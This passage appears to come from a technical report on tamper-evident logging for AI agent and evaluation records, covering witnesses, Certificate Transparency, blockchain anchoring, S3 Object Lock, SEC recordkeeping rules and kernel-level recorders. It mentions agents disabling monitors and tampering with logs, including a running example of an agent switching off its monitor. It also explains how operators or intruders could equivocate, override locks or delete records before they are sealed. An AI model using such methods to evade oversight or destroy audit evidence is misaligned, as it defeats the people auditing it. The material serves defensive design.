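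Comparing the two log heads exposes this equivocation. Both heads cover eight entries and carry the developer's signature, but their roots differ. The board or the regulator can show the pair to anyone as evidence without revealing the log's contents. If the heads cover different numbers of entries, the holders ask for a consistency proof, which the developer cannot produce if the versions diverged before the smaller head. The obstacle is usually organisational, because the holders have to know about each other and a developer that equivocates has good reason to keep them apart.

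Three arrangements get around this. The holders can exchange heads among themselves, which engineers call gossip. The operator can publish its heads where everyone sees the same ones. Or an outside party, called a *witness*, can keep or countersign the heads.

### What a witness checks

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies how a log obtains a countersignature, or cosignature, over the internet. (A log with no network connection needs another way to get its heads out.)

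1. The log's software sends the witness its new signed head, the size of the last head that the witness cosigned, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the signature, and checks that the stated size matches its own record.
3. It verifies the consistency proof. If the two sizes are equal, the roots must be identical.
4. It stores the new head, and only then returns a cosignature with the time.

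The witness must check the size and store the new head in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could leave it with the older head on record, and the log could then grow a second version from that point. The witness needs to keep only the latest head for each log. It never sees the entries, so a developer can use outside witnesses without showing them confidential transcripts. For the same reason, a witness cannot tell whether the entries are true or sensible. *Monitors* read the log itself to check that.

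A witness that has cosigned the board's version will refuse the regulator's version. But the developer might take the regulator's version to a different witness. Sigsum (2022), a project that designs small transparency logs, explained in a mailing-list discussion that a cosignature shows only that nobody has presented a conflicting version to the witness that signed it. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one honest witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but showing that everyone sees the same log takes an agreed number of cosignatures from a fixed group.

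### How many witnesses must be honest

Suppose there are n witnesses, ordinary readers accept a head with c cosignatures, and monitors accept one with m. If the developer shows readers one version and monitors another, at least c + m − n witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness signs only one version, so these witnesses must all be dishonest. Readers are therefore safe from this attack as long as fewer than c + m − n witnesses are dishonest.

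Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives an example with ten witnesses. If readers require three cosignatures, monitors have to see at least eight to guarantee that the two sets share one witness (3 + 8 − 10 = 1). A split view would still be possible if that shared witness were dishonest. If monitors require all ten, the overlap is three, and all three witnesses would have to collude.

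The keyserver in Valsorda's article, a public directory of encryption keys, has three witnesses: a Google team called TrustFabric, the VPN company Mullvad, and Valsorda's own firm Geomys, which also runs the log. Readers require cosignatures from two of them. If monitors apply the same rule, a reader and a monitor may again have only one witness in common. Geomys could therefore show TrustFabric one version of the log and Mullvad another, and cosign both. Monitors can prevent this by requiring all three cosignatures. The witness protocol doesn't specify how monitors should obtain the larger set of cosignatures they need.

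The number of witnesses can also be misleading. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world run fifteen small, dedicated witness machines called ArmoredWitness devices. But it lists Google's TrustFabric team, which operates the network, as the only party whose reputation backs the network. Someone who suspects Google might therefore count the fifteen devices as a single witness.

Sigsum's design assumes that an attacker controls both the log and the signing keys of the organisation using it. Its security depends entirely on keeping the number of misbehaving witnesses below the threshold. Witnesses fetch new heads at least once a minute and reject any head more than five minutes old, so a cosigned head can take five to ten minutes to appear. This delay adds to the *exposure window*, the time between an event and the moment its record is committed beyond the attacker's reach.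 At 40 tool calls a minute, a ten-minute window leaves up to 400 calls at risk. Valsorda's server contacts its witnesses directly and waits less than a second.

Readers can also query witnesses themselves, as *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes for a log of software signatures. One honest witness that has seen a different version of the log is then enough to reveal the discrepancy, but an attacker who controls the reader's network connection can block access to that witness.

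### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency (CT) is the best-known deployment of these ideas. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has signed the site's certificate. If an authority also signed a certificate for an impostor, the site's owner might never find out. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, and owners or monitoring services search the logs for certificates the owners did not request.

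The operator of a log answers each submitted certificate with a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log. Stark and Thompson (2020), in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, observed that the Chrome browser checked the receipt's signature, but not whether the operator had kept the promise. They proposed having browsers check that too. Thompson (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, expected most users to make few such checks or none. Under the default setting, a browser can send at most three reports ever, to limit how much the checks reveal about its user.

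The main protection comes from using several logs. Chrome requires receipts from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, and at least two different operators must run those logs. Hiding a certificate from monitors would require all of those operators to break their promises to log it, so one honest operator is enough to expose it, provided somebody reads that operator's log. Chrome stops enforcing the rule if its list of recognised logs is more than 70 days old.

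Log design has changed since RFC 6962. Under the newer design, Static CT, an operator publishes the log as plain files, or "tiles", that anyone can download (Let's Encrypt, 2025, *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*). The operator also adds each batch of certificates to the log before issuing receipts, which removes the delay between promising to include a certificate and including it. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, scheduled its RFC 6962 logs to shut down on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*), and now runs only Static CT logs. Chrome used to require at least one receipt from an RFC 6962 log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that rule on behalf of the Chrome team, and the current policy does not contain it.

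Google plans a larger change, called Merkle Tree Certificates. Currently, an authority signs a certificate and separately has it logged. Under the new system, the authority would sign one log head for what may be millions of certificates, and a website would send the browser an inclusion proof. An authority could then no longer issue a certificate without putting it in a tree. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) schedules the first public certificates for early 2027 and the admission of more authorities for the third quarter. DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@*, expects Chrome to require one cosignature from the authority and another from a mirror, which is a full copy of the log run by a different organisation. These details are not final.

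| Arrangement | What has to hold for a second version to come to light |
|---|---|
| Clients pass heads to auditors (Crosby and Wallach) | At least one honest auditor receives heads from both versions |
| Readers query witnesses directly | The reader can reach one honest witness that saw the other version |
| Readers require c of n cosignatures, monitors m of n | Fewer than c + m − n witnesses are dishonest |
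| Certificate Transparency in Chrome | At least one operator behind the certificate's receipts is honest |
| Merkle Tree Certificates, as planned | Either the authority or the operator of the mirror is honest |

Browsers reject certificates without Certificate Transparency (CT) receipts, so certificate authorities have to use the logs. An AI developer's log normally lacks this advantage, because nobody rejects an unlogged safety evaluation unless a regulator or customer makes logging a condition.

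### Where to anchor a log head

An operator can rebuild a tree on its own machine as easily as it can rebuild a chain. Zhang accepts that someone with full control of the computer could stop the recorder, edit the stored events and construct a new tree, and that detecting this requires roots held elsewhere. *Anchoring* means putting a log head where the operator cannot later change it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares four places to anchor a log head.

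The simplest anchor is a *signed digest*, in which the operator signs the head and sends it to the other party. This takes almost no effort, but the recipient has to keep the digest, because the operator can sign a rewritten log with the same key. Recipients also have to compare digests with each other to detect an operator that shows them different versions of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues put AWS's hourly CloudTrail digests in this category, and note that they do little to help a customer in a dispute with AWS.

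The operator can instead submit its head to a *transparency log* that another organisation runs. Verifiers then rely on that organisation being honest or, if the log has witnesses, on enough of the witnesses being honest. Bindschaedler and colleagues rate the cost as low. Running a whole log is more expensive. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports Valsorda's figure of about $10,000 a year for one Static CT log, though such a log handles far more traffic than a log of AI developers' heads would. Witnesses do so little work that, according to Valsorda, organisations can run them for free as a public service.

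A *timestamp authority* follows another internet standard, RFC 3161. The operator sends a hash, and the authority returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. Verifiers have to trust the authority's key and clock. Bindschaedler and colleagues again rate the cost as low. A timestamp is good evidence against backdating, since a developer that rewrites its log in June cannot get a timestamp from March. It does not prevent equivocation, because the authority signs any hash it receives, and a developer that prepares two versions of the log at the time can have both stamped.

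The fourth option is a *public blockchain*, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and anyone can read. The verifier relies on the network to keep running and not to rewrite settled transactions. Bindschaedler and colleagues rate its cost as medium, the highest of the four. They see its particular advantage as not requiring the parties to a dispute to have agreed on a trusted intermediary beforehand. The parties do have to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator. If one account anchors two roots for the same stretch of log, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct. But an operator could tell the board about one account and the regulator about another, so it has to publish its account where everyone will see the same statement.

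| Anchor | What the verifier relies on | Cost | Exposes a second version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The operator's key, and a recipient who keeps the digest | Negligible | Only if recipients compare digests |
| Transparency log | The log's operator or its witnesses | Low | Yes, if someone watches the operator's entries |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | The authority's key and clock | Low | No |
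| Public blockchain | The network's continued operation | Medium | Yes, if everyone knows the operator's one account |

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that an anchor shows only that a hash existed no later than the anchoring time. If the developer anchors R_8 at 11:20, this does not prove that task 3 ran at 09:21, or that it ran at all. The order of anchors on a blockchain can depend on fees and network delays, so it is unreliable evidence of the order of events. Software that needs to establish that order has to number and chain the events itself.

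Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only where the parties share no neutral intermediary. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for an organisation's internal audits. Where two parties have agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler. A regulator can usually name such a service in advance, so most AI safety records probably don't need a blockchain. A witnessed transparency log is a better choice than a timestamp authority if the worry is that the developer will show different logs to different people.

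### The Agent Flight Recorder

In a study published in September 2026, Bindschaedler and colleagues also built and tested a recorder. For each action an agent takes, it records the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the versions of the software involved, and any delegation from another agent. It does not record the model's reasoning.

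The recorder chains the events and groups them into batches, normally of 100. It builds a Merkle tree over each batch t, with root M_t, and links the batches by computing S_t = H(M_t ‖ S_{t−1}). Only S_t, which is 32 bytes, and a reference to the previous value go on the blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the reference in the next entry no longer matches. An operator can encrypt each event with a separate key and give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. But if a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a batch, whoever receives it can read every event in that batch.

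The study compared five configurations, each adding one layer to the one before. To measure speed and storage, the researchers generated artificial streams of 10,000 events and repeated the measurements 30 times. To test tampering, they attacked a 10,000-event log at its last two entries and at eight other positions spread through it.

| Configuration | Median time per event | Slowest 1% of events take at least | Bytes per event | Edits detected | Forks detected |
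|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logging | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| + structured events | 6.0 µs | 10 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| + hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| + Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| + blockchain anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The full recorder takes about 48 microseconds for a typical event, roughly 27 more than plain logging. Every hundredth event takes much longer because the recorder must also seal the batch and sign a blockchain transaction. A system in regular use could do this in the background. In five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in all, the full recorder added about 14 microseconds.

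The hash chain check caught edits at nine of ten positions, which is the 90% figure. It missed an edit to the final entry because no later entry contains that entry's hash. Deletions gave the same result, while reordering was caught at every position. An edit at a random place in the log would hit the final entry once in 10,000 times. Once the tree covers the final entry, changing that entry produces a hash that doesn't match the recorded leaf. There were no false alarms.

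However, the simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes after changing an entry. The chain check could miss a change to the final entry only if it had no outside copy of the final hash, and without that copy, an attacker who recomputed the later hashes would have escaped detection at all ten positions. Such an attacker would also have escaped detection by the tree without anchoring, since anyone who can edit the log can also rebuild the tree. Only the anchored configuration would detect a more thorough attacker's changes, and only in batches already on the blockchain.

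Anchoring was also the only configuration that detected equivocation, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call a fork. They recorded a second version of the log with a separate recorder and compared its values with the anchored values of the first. The values differed at all ten fork positions, as they must if the hash function works. The study did not test a timestamp authority, a transparency log or signed digests, so it does not show that a blockchain detects more than a witnessed log would.

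The researchers sent 100 anchoring transactions to a test network to measure the computation each required, then estimated prices from assumed fees. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum. At one event a second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of events exposed. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds but raise the layer-2 cost to $22.95, while batches of 1,000 lower the cost to 23 cents but leave up to about 17 minutes of events exposed. A group of agents that makes 40 tool calls a minute, or 57,600 a day, would pay about $1.32 a day on layer 2 with batches of 100. Actual costs and exposure times would vary because fees fluctuate and agents tend to work in bursts.

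Structured events also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack through a malicious document, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only that one. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the researchers wrote both the incidents and the questions, and compared their recorder with plain text logs instead of an established audit product.

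Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their workloads were mostly artificial, and they exclude completeness from their goals. If an agent's action bypasses the recorder, no check on the log will reveal it. An operator could delay anchoring to gain time to change records, and only an outsider watching for regular anchors would notice. The blockchain does not store the events themselves, so the operator needs a second copy of its records in case it loses the first.

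## Write-once storage and what can override it

Operators cannot restore a lost entry from a log head, so they keep the entries themselves in write-once storage, also called WORM ("write once, read many") storage.

### From optical disks to software locks

Early write-once media included optical disks such as CD-ROMs and DVDs, which the recorder marks permanently so that nobody can rewrite them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1997) changed its rules to let broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers, keep records electronically. The SEC had optical disks in mind when it required a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Someone can still throw a disk away and write another, so the rule also makes firms give each disk a serial number and a date, which help an examiner tell the disks apart.

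A software lock works on ordinary rewritable disks. The system stores an expiry date with each record and blocks any change or deletion before then. Afterwards the operator can delete the record and reuse the space. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) accepted such systems, as long as the lock is built into the system and nobody can switch it off. It did not accept passwords or approval procedures, which only make alteration less likely. It also rejected systems that only take a fingerprint of each record, because this reveals changes but doesn't preserve the original.

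A software lock leaves the underlying disk rewritable. Oprea and Bowers point out in *Authentic Time-Stamps for Archival Storage* that an insider with full privileges and physical access to the disks can bypass the software. They mention tamper-resistant hardware as a possible defence, but it slows the system considerably.

### One log in Amazon S3

Amazon's cloud storage service, S3, has a software lock called Object Lock. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes its rules. Suppose the developer's bucket (a top-level container for files) locks every new file for seven years in compliance mode, the stricter of the lock's two modes. The harness uploads the finished evaluation log at 11:20 on 1 December 2026.

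1. S3 stores the file as a version with its own ID. It adds seven years to the version's creation time and saves the result, 1 December 2033, as the expiry date of the lock.
2. In January, an administrator uploads a log in which task 3 passed, under the same file name. S3 accepts this as a second version and leaves the first one locked. Anyone who asks for the file by name now gets the false log, so an auditor needs to ask for the full list of versions.
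3. The administrator tries to delete the first version by its ID. S3 refuses and returns the error "403 Forbidden".
4. The administrator deletes the file by name alone. S3 reports success, but it has only placed a delete marker on top of the two versions. The file seems to have gone, although both versions are still there.
5. On 1 December 2033 the lock expires. From then on, anyone with ordinary permission to delete files can remove the log.

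An operator that does not know how long it will need a record can use a *legal hold*, which keeps a version locked with no end date, even after the retention period runs out. Any user with the relevant permission can remove the hold, so by itself it gives little protection against an administrator.

An *event hold* suits records whose retention period should begin with a later event, such as the withdrawal of a model. If the developer chooses a duration of two years and releases the hold on 1 March 2028, S3 fixes the expiry date at 1 March 2030. The developer can also set a minimum date, in case someone releases the hold too early.

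### Governance mode, compliance mode and closing the account

Object Lock's weaker setting, governance mode, stops most users from deleting a locked file. A user with a special permission can still delete the file or change its lock if the request includes an override header. Amazon's web console adds that header by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked log there without explicitly choosing to override the lock.

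In compliance mode nobody can do this, including the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. Users can extend the retention period but cannot shorten it or switch the file to governance mode. Mistakes are therefore hard to undo. If someone types 70 years instead of seven, the developer will pay to store the file for 70 years. AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first.

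| Action before the expiry date | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the locked version | Users with the override permission | Nobody |
| Shorten the retention period | Users with the override permission | Nobody |
| Extend the retention period | Users who can set retention periods | Users who can set retention periods |
| Close the whole account | Possible | Possible |

According to AWS, the only way to delete a file in compliance mode early is to delete the account that holds it. After a customer closes an account, AWS allows 90 days to reopen it and then deletes its contents. A company that manages accounts as a group can close member accounts from a central console or with a command-line tool. So a seven-year lock can end about three months after someone closes the account.

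Closing the account may destroy other evidence too. According to AWS's documentation for its China regions, a CloudTrail trail survives the closure, but a bucket in the closed account does not. If the trail delivered its files to that bucket, they are lost along with the evaluation log.

A developer can reduce this risk by keeping locked logs in a separate account that the release team does not control. To satisfy an outsider who suspects the whole company, another organisation would have to own the account.

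### Where the guarantee ends

A lock protects a file only after it is uploaded. In 2003 the Securities Industry Association asked the SEC to stop requiring write-once devices, and the association's lawyer, Scott Kursman, told Computerworld that such devices do not prevent brokers from changing documents before archiving them. In the example, anyone who could write to the harness's disk could have changed entry 4 between 09:21 and 11:20, and S3 would then have locked the altered log for seven years. The harness could shorten this window to seconds by uploading each entry as a separate file, but a busy group of agents would then produce tens of thousands of files a day.

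A badly chosen retention period can also leave a log unprotected. According to AWS, S3 accepts periods as short as one day. A setting on an individual file overrides the bucket's default, so a harness could lock an embarrassing log for only one day in a bucket that normally locks files for seven years. The bucket's owner can prevent this with a policy that sets a minimum period. In its 2003 guidance, the SEC recommended that systems keep a record permanently if nobody has specified a period.

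Any lock with an expiry date depends on a clock. When S3 applies a bucket's default period, it uses its own timestamp, so a wrong clock on the harness doesn't affect the lock. But some harnesses calculate the expiry date themselves. If the harness's clock is six years slow, a lock meant to last seven years lasts only one. If the operator runs its own storage hardware, an administrator may be able to end a lock early by moving the hardware's clock forward, unless the product prevents this.

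A locked log also becomes unreadable if the harness encrypted it and the operator loses the key, even if the storage preserves all seven years of data. A software lock cannot protect a disk from fire or mechanical failure, so operators need a second copy elsewhere. The SEC's current rule requires broker-dealers to have a backup set of records or another form of redundancy.

With cloud storage, the customer also has to trust the provider, whose engineers control both the software and the disks. The consultancy Cohasset Associates has assessed Object Lock for use under the SEC's rule and similar ones. Its assessment is useful evidence about the product's design, but little evidence about what a particular Amazon employee could do. The SEC also bars broker-dealers from signing contracts that let a storage provider delete or withhold their records in a payment dispute. The AI Act's logging articles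 contain no such condition.

### Why a lock proves little to an outsider

If the developer gives a regulator a log and says it comes from a locked bucket, the regulator can't confirm this from the file alone. The developer might have kept the file on an ordinary disk until yesterday, or might have two locked buckets, one with the failure and one with five passes. S3 holds the creation and expiry dates, so the regulator would need access to the account or a statement from Amazon to check them. Even then, the regulator would learn only about the buckets it knew to ask about.

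If the regulator had received a hash of the log at 11:20 on 1 December, it could check for later changes without relying on the developer or Amazon. Oprea and Bowers designed a system that provides this kind of evidence for a whole archive. Its server periodically sends an outside party one short commitment to all the documents.

The system can also prove that a document was absent. Its tree assigns each document a position based on its hash. With three-bit hashes, a document whose hash is 010 is reached from the top by going left, right, then left. If the position for 100 is empty, the organisation can prove that it was empty when the outside party received the commitment. A developer that says it first learned of a fault in January could use such a proof to show that the incident report was not in its archive in December. However, the proof applies only to that exact file. Changing one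 comma gives the report a new hash and a new position, so the developer could have archived an almost identical report in December.

Oprea and Bowers assume that when the server archives a document, a dishonest insider usually does not know whether it will become incriminating. This is plausible for company email but much less so for a safety evaluation, because the person running the test knows at the time that a failure will block the release.

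### The SEC's comparison of locks and audit trails

On 12 October 2022, the SEC (2022) voted to revise its recordkeeping rule, Rule 17a-4, to let broker-dealers choose between locked storage and an audit trail. A firm that chooses the audit trail must record every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The firm must also be able to re-create the original record.

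The main arguments for the change were cost and convenience. According to the SEC in the Federal Register (2022), many firms kept a write-once system only to satisfy the rule. It held static snapshots that were hard to search, while the firms did their business on other systems that changed with every trade. Even SEC examiners usually asked for data from the business systems.

The SEC estimated that a large firm would pay $10 million to build a write-once system and $1.2 million a year to maintain it, compared with $1 million and $120,000 a year for an audit-trail system. The write-once figures came from trade associations that had petitioned for the change, so they may be too high. The SEC expected about 100 firms to build new audit-trail systems and none to build a new write-once system.

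The SEC also had reasons to keep the write-once option. Many firms already had such a system, and making them all switch could have been especially expensive for the smaller ones. The SEC also thought that write-once storage might suit some records, such as emails. Its staff would ask for the write-once copy instead of the business copy only when they suspected that someone had altered a record. This suggests that the write-once copy is better evidence in a dispute, even if it is less convenient otherwise.

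Some firms and trade groups wanted a looser rule, like the US futures regulator's, that would require only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a specific result it could test. Under either of its two options, an examiner can ask for the original record and see whether the firm produces it.

Under the SEC's audit-trail option, the trail must preserve enough to re-create the original record, so tamper evidence alone, such as a list of hashes, would not satisfy the rule. The rule also does not require a hash chain or an outside witness. The SEC designed the option to protect records as well as write-once storage does. That seems reasonable for accidental changes and for staff without special privileges, but optimistic for an administrator who can edit both a record and its audit trail.

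The SEC dropped a proposed requirement to re-create interim versions of records, and confirmed that the audit trail only has to cover the final records its rules require. A similar rule for AI evaluations might cover the published scores but not an earlier run with worse scores.

The SEC may revise its recordkeeping rules again. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that two proposals were on the agency's agenda for October 2026. One would clarify or remove a test that determines which communications broker-dealers must keep, which is separate from how they store them.

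### Deleting personal data from a locked log

Agent transcripts often contain names, addresses and private messages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, with exceptions such as data that an operator must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The AI Act's logging duty, once it applies, might justify keeping a transcript for six months, but the operator would need another justification for the rest of a seven-year lock.

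In compliance mode, the operator cannot delete one person's data early without closing the whole account. Governance mode allows the deletion, but it requires the same permission a dishonest administrator would use.

*Crypto-erasure* makes data unreadable without deleting it. The operator encrypts each record with a separate key and destroys the key when it has to erase the record. For example, if an agent's transcript includes the record "Sent Ana Ruiz's medical certificate to the insurer", the operator can destroy that record's key. The encrypted record stays in storage, but no one can decrypt it.

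1. The harness generates a random key k and a random 32-byte value r, and encrypts r and the text together: C = Enc(k, r ‖ P).
2. It puts C in locked storage and k in a separate key store that allows deletion. In the log entry it writes only the hash h = H(r ‖ P).
3. As long as k exists, an auditor with access to it can decrypt C, recompute the hash and compare it with h.
4. Ruiz asks for erasure, and the operator destroys every copy of k and any readable copies of the text. Nobody can now read C. The log entry still contains h, so the hash chain and all earlier log heads remain valid.

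The random value r prevents anyone from guessing the text and confirming the guess against h.

Kodathala's gateway for agents' tool calls uses a variant of this method. When a person asks for erasure, the gateway clears the encrypted contents of the relevant rows but keeps the rows, so the hash chain stays intact. This requires storage that allows deletion. With write-once storage, the encrypted data has to stay, so the operator can only destroy the key.

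The event keys in the Agent Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues are unsuitable for crypto-erasure, because the recorder derives each one from a batch key, and each batch key from one master secret. An operator that deleted a single event's key could calculate it again. Crypto-erasure would require an independent random key for each event, or at least for each person.

After an erasure, an auditor can see that the entry existed but cannot read it. An operator could misuse this to hide an incident, so the log should also record who requested and who approved each erasure. Anyone who can wipe the key store can also make the entire log unreadable without touching the locked files.

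The GDPR does not define erasure or mention the destruction of keys, so it is unclear whether crypto-erasure counts as erasure. An operator can argue that data is personal only if someone has a reasonably likely means of identifying the person, and that nobody can do so from C without the key. But the operator may find it hard to prove that no backup contains the key, and someone may eventually break the encryption. The hash might also remain personal data if the same log entry includes Ruiz's user ID. It is safer to keep personal data out of the locked log and store it where the operator can delete it.

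### Locked storage and cryptographic evidence compared

| | Locked storage | Hashes, with log heads held outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to change a stored entry | The storage refuses until the expiry date | The change may succeed, but a checker can detect it |
| Recovering the original | Possible, unless the operator loses the disk, key or account | Impossible from the hashes alone |
| Whom an outsider has to trust | The operator and the storage provider | Whoever holds the log heads |
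| Two versions for two audiences | The lock does not reveal them | The holders can discover them by comparing heads |
| When protection begins | When the file reaches the storage | When the head leaves the operator's control |
| Deleting personal data | Blocked until the expiry date | Possible if the hash remains |

Operators often combine witnessed log heads with locked storage because each covers weaknesses in the other. In the evaluation, the harness could send a log head to an outside witness after every entry and upload the whole log to locked storage at the end. If someone changed entry 4 at 10:00, the uploaded log would not match the head from 09:21. If someone tried to delete the log in January, S3 would reject the request. If someone closed the account, the entries would be lost, but the last head sent to the witness would still show that a log with eight entries had existed.

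AWS customers can set up a similar combination for their cloud records by having CloudTrail deliver its log files and signed digests to a locked bucket in a different account.

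## Protecting the recorder on a machine that may be compromised

Locks and witnesses protect a record only after it leaves the machine that produced it. Entry 4 of the evaluation log records that the agent in task 3 switched off its monitor at 09:21. That record passed through several stages on a machine that an intruder, or the agent itself, might have controlled. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) reports that audits after recent escapes from isolated environments found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. Human intruders do the same, and *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta et al., 2020) cites reports that 72% of incident response specialists have come across tampered logs.

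### From event to stored record

| Step | What normally happens | What an intruder with full control can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The harness or operating system notices the event and describes it | Stop the recorder or feed it false events | Run the recorder outside the system it records, and treat silence as an alarm |
| Buffering | The record waits in memory | Change or discard it | Seal or send the record before the event goes ahead |
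| Sealing | Software computes an authentication tag | Seal false records with the current key | Destroy each key after use, which protects earlier records only |
| Transmission | The machine sends a batch of records elsewhere | Block or delay the batch | Number the records and send a regular signal even when nothing happens |
| Storage | The receiver saves the batch | Delete it, if the receiver obeys the machine | Use a receiver that accepts only additions |

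Once an intruder controls the recorder, nothing can make its new records trustworthy. But intruders usually start with limited access, and the machine can record the steps they take to gain full control. The defences are meant to secure those records before the intruder can reach them. Sealing a record only makes changes detectable, so an intruder can still delete it for good until a copy is stored out of reach.

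### Copying records to a log server

The simplest defence is to send each record to another machine immediately and delay the event until that machine confirms receipt. This is too slow for a complete log of an operating system's activity, which can grow by hundreds of thousands of entries a second. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) reports that writing one 512-byte block over a fast internal link took 19.4 microseconds, while writing 2,000 blocks together took 535. Writing them separately would take about 70 times as long, and a network is slower still. Audit systems therefore send records in batches, often tens of seconds apart, but an intruder may need only a few hundred milliseconds to tamper with records that have not yet been sent.

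Agent tool calls are much less frequent than operating system records. If a confirmation takes a fifth of a second, waiting for it will barely slow an agent that makes a call every few seconds. An operator can therefore copy every tool call immediately, even if the operating system's records have to be batched.

The server can still become a bottleneck. Seyedkazemi Ardebili sent agent records from 314 machines in ten regions to one collection service. The service lost nothing, but it never handled more than 61.6 requests a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. A record that exists only on the sending machine is exposed during that delay. Paccagnella and colleagues also point out that a central server is a single point of failure, since an intruder who reaches it can erase everyone's logs.

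### Sealing inside the kernel

The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request from a program to open a file, send data or start another program. Linux's standard audit system logs these requests in the kernel and queues the records for an ordinary program, which writes them to disk. If that program also seals the records, an intruder who gains full control of the machine quickly enough can alter them while they are still in the queue.

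*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier systems that closed this gap by sealing records in the kernel. KennyLoggings gave each record its own key and tag, as Schneier and Kelsey had, but stored the tags unencrypted, which left the log open to truncation. QuickLog2 combined all the tags into one, as in Ma and Tsudik's scheme, and was faster but could not show which record had changed. Both required administrators to rebuild parts of the kernel. QuickLog2 also lost between 31% and 98% of records in stress tests, so an attacker could remove evidence just by keeping the machine busy.

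Their own system, Nitro, uses eBPF, a Linux feature that loads small programs into a running kernel. Each processor core has its own key and combined tag. Nitro replaces the key after every record and occasionally saves an encrypted copy of the tag, so an auditor can narrow down where a change occurred. It lost at most 2.2% of records in the same stress tests and performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems.

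Nitro's threat model assumes that the kernel is uncompromised until the intruder gains full control, and that Nitro has just enough time before then to seal the records of the attack. Sealed records then wait in two memory buffers. In the tested configuration, Nitro empties the first every 200 milliseconds and the second every second, so a record may take about 1.2 seconds to leave the kernel. An intruder can delete the record during that time, and an auditor would notice the loss but could not recover the record.

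### A separate logging device

A logging device next to the machine can preserve the records themselves. HardLog, a prototype by Ahmad and colleagues, was a small computer board connected by USB. It accepted new records, but only a remote administrator using an encrypted connection could have old ones changed or deleted. The design assumes a remote intruder who takes over the operating system but cannot physically touch the device.

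HardLog treats events differently according to how likely they are to give an intruder control. Before a program starts or changes its privileges, the machine waits for the device to confirm that it has received every record so far. File and network events go ahead at once, and their records follow within a maximum delay of

d = 2t + c

where t is the time needed to send a full buffer and receive confirmation, and c is the time needed to free the processor and other resources. The factor of two covers a record that arrives just after a transfer has begun. The prototype achieved a maximum of 15 milliseconds and slowed programs by an average of 6.3%.

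That speed seemed sufficient when the quickest known attack took hundreds of milliseconds. Researchers later tampered with logs in about five milliseconds, using a simple attack on their own machine. A later system, OmniLog, stores every record as the event occurs. However, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues consider such designs impractical for ordinary and cloud machines because they need special hardware. Microsoft archived the code for Ahmad and colleagues' prototype on 1 August 2025.

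A device such as HardLog has an advantage over seals alone because it does not raise a false alarm after a crash. A crashing machine may lose the latest tags from memory, and a log that depends on those tags, as HardLog does not, then fails its check as though someone had tampered with it.

### A trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of the processor that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change. *AI Identity* (2026) describes it as protecting code even from the owner of the hardware, but the systems that use TEEs for logging have weaker guarantees. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, and Paccagnella and colleagues assume that the code inside does not leak its keys through patterns of memory use. A TEE therefore protects logs better against an intruder than against an operator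 who keeps the machine in its own building.

Custos, the system by Paccagnella and colleagues, is an early example. It assumes an intruder who takes full control of one or more machines in a large organisation. It works as follows:

1. The TEE adds each new log record to a running hash.
2. When another machine requests an audit, the TEE signs the hash and starts a new block of records.
3. The audited machine sends the records and the signature, and the auditor recomputes the hash.

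Custos signs only at audits, which lets it process over a million records a second, compared with at most 1,266 for an earlier logger based on a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the same hardware. Custos slowed intensive workloads by 2% to 7% and added 3% to network traffic. If an intruder kills the logger, its saved state no longer matches a hardware counter that advances at every start, and the next audit reveals the mismatch.

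To avoid relying on one server, machines can audit each other at random and keep copies of each other's logs. Suppose a compromised machine has 100 peers, 50 of which are also compromised, and its log must reach four of them. The chance that all four copies go to compromised peers is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) ≈ 5.9%

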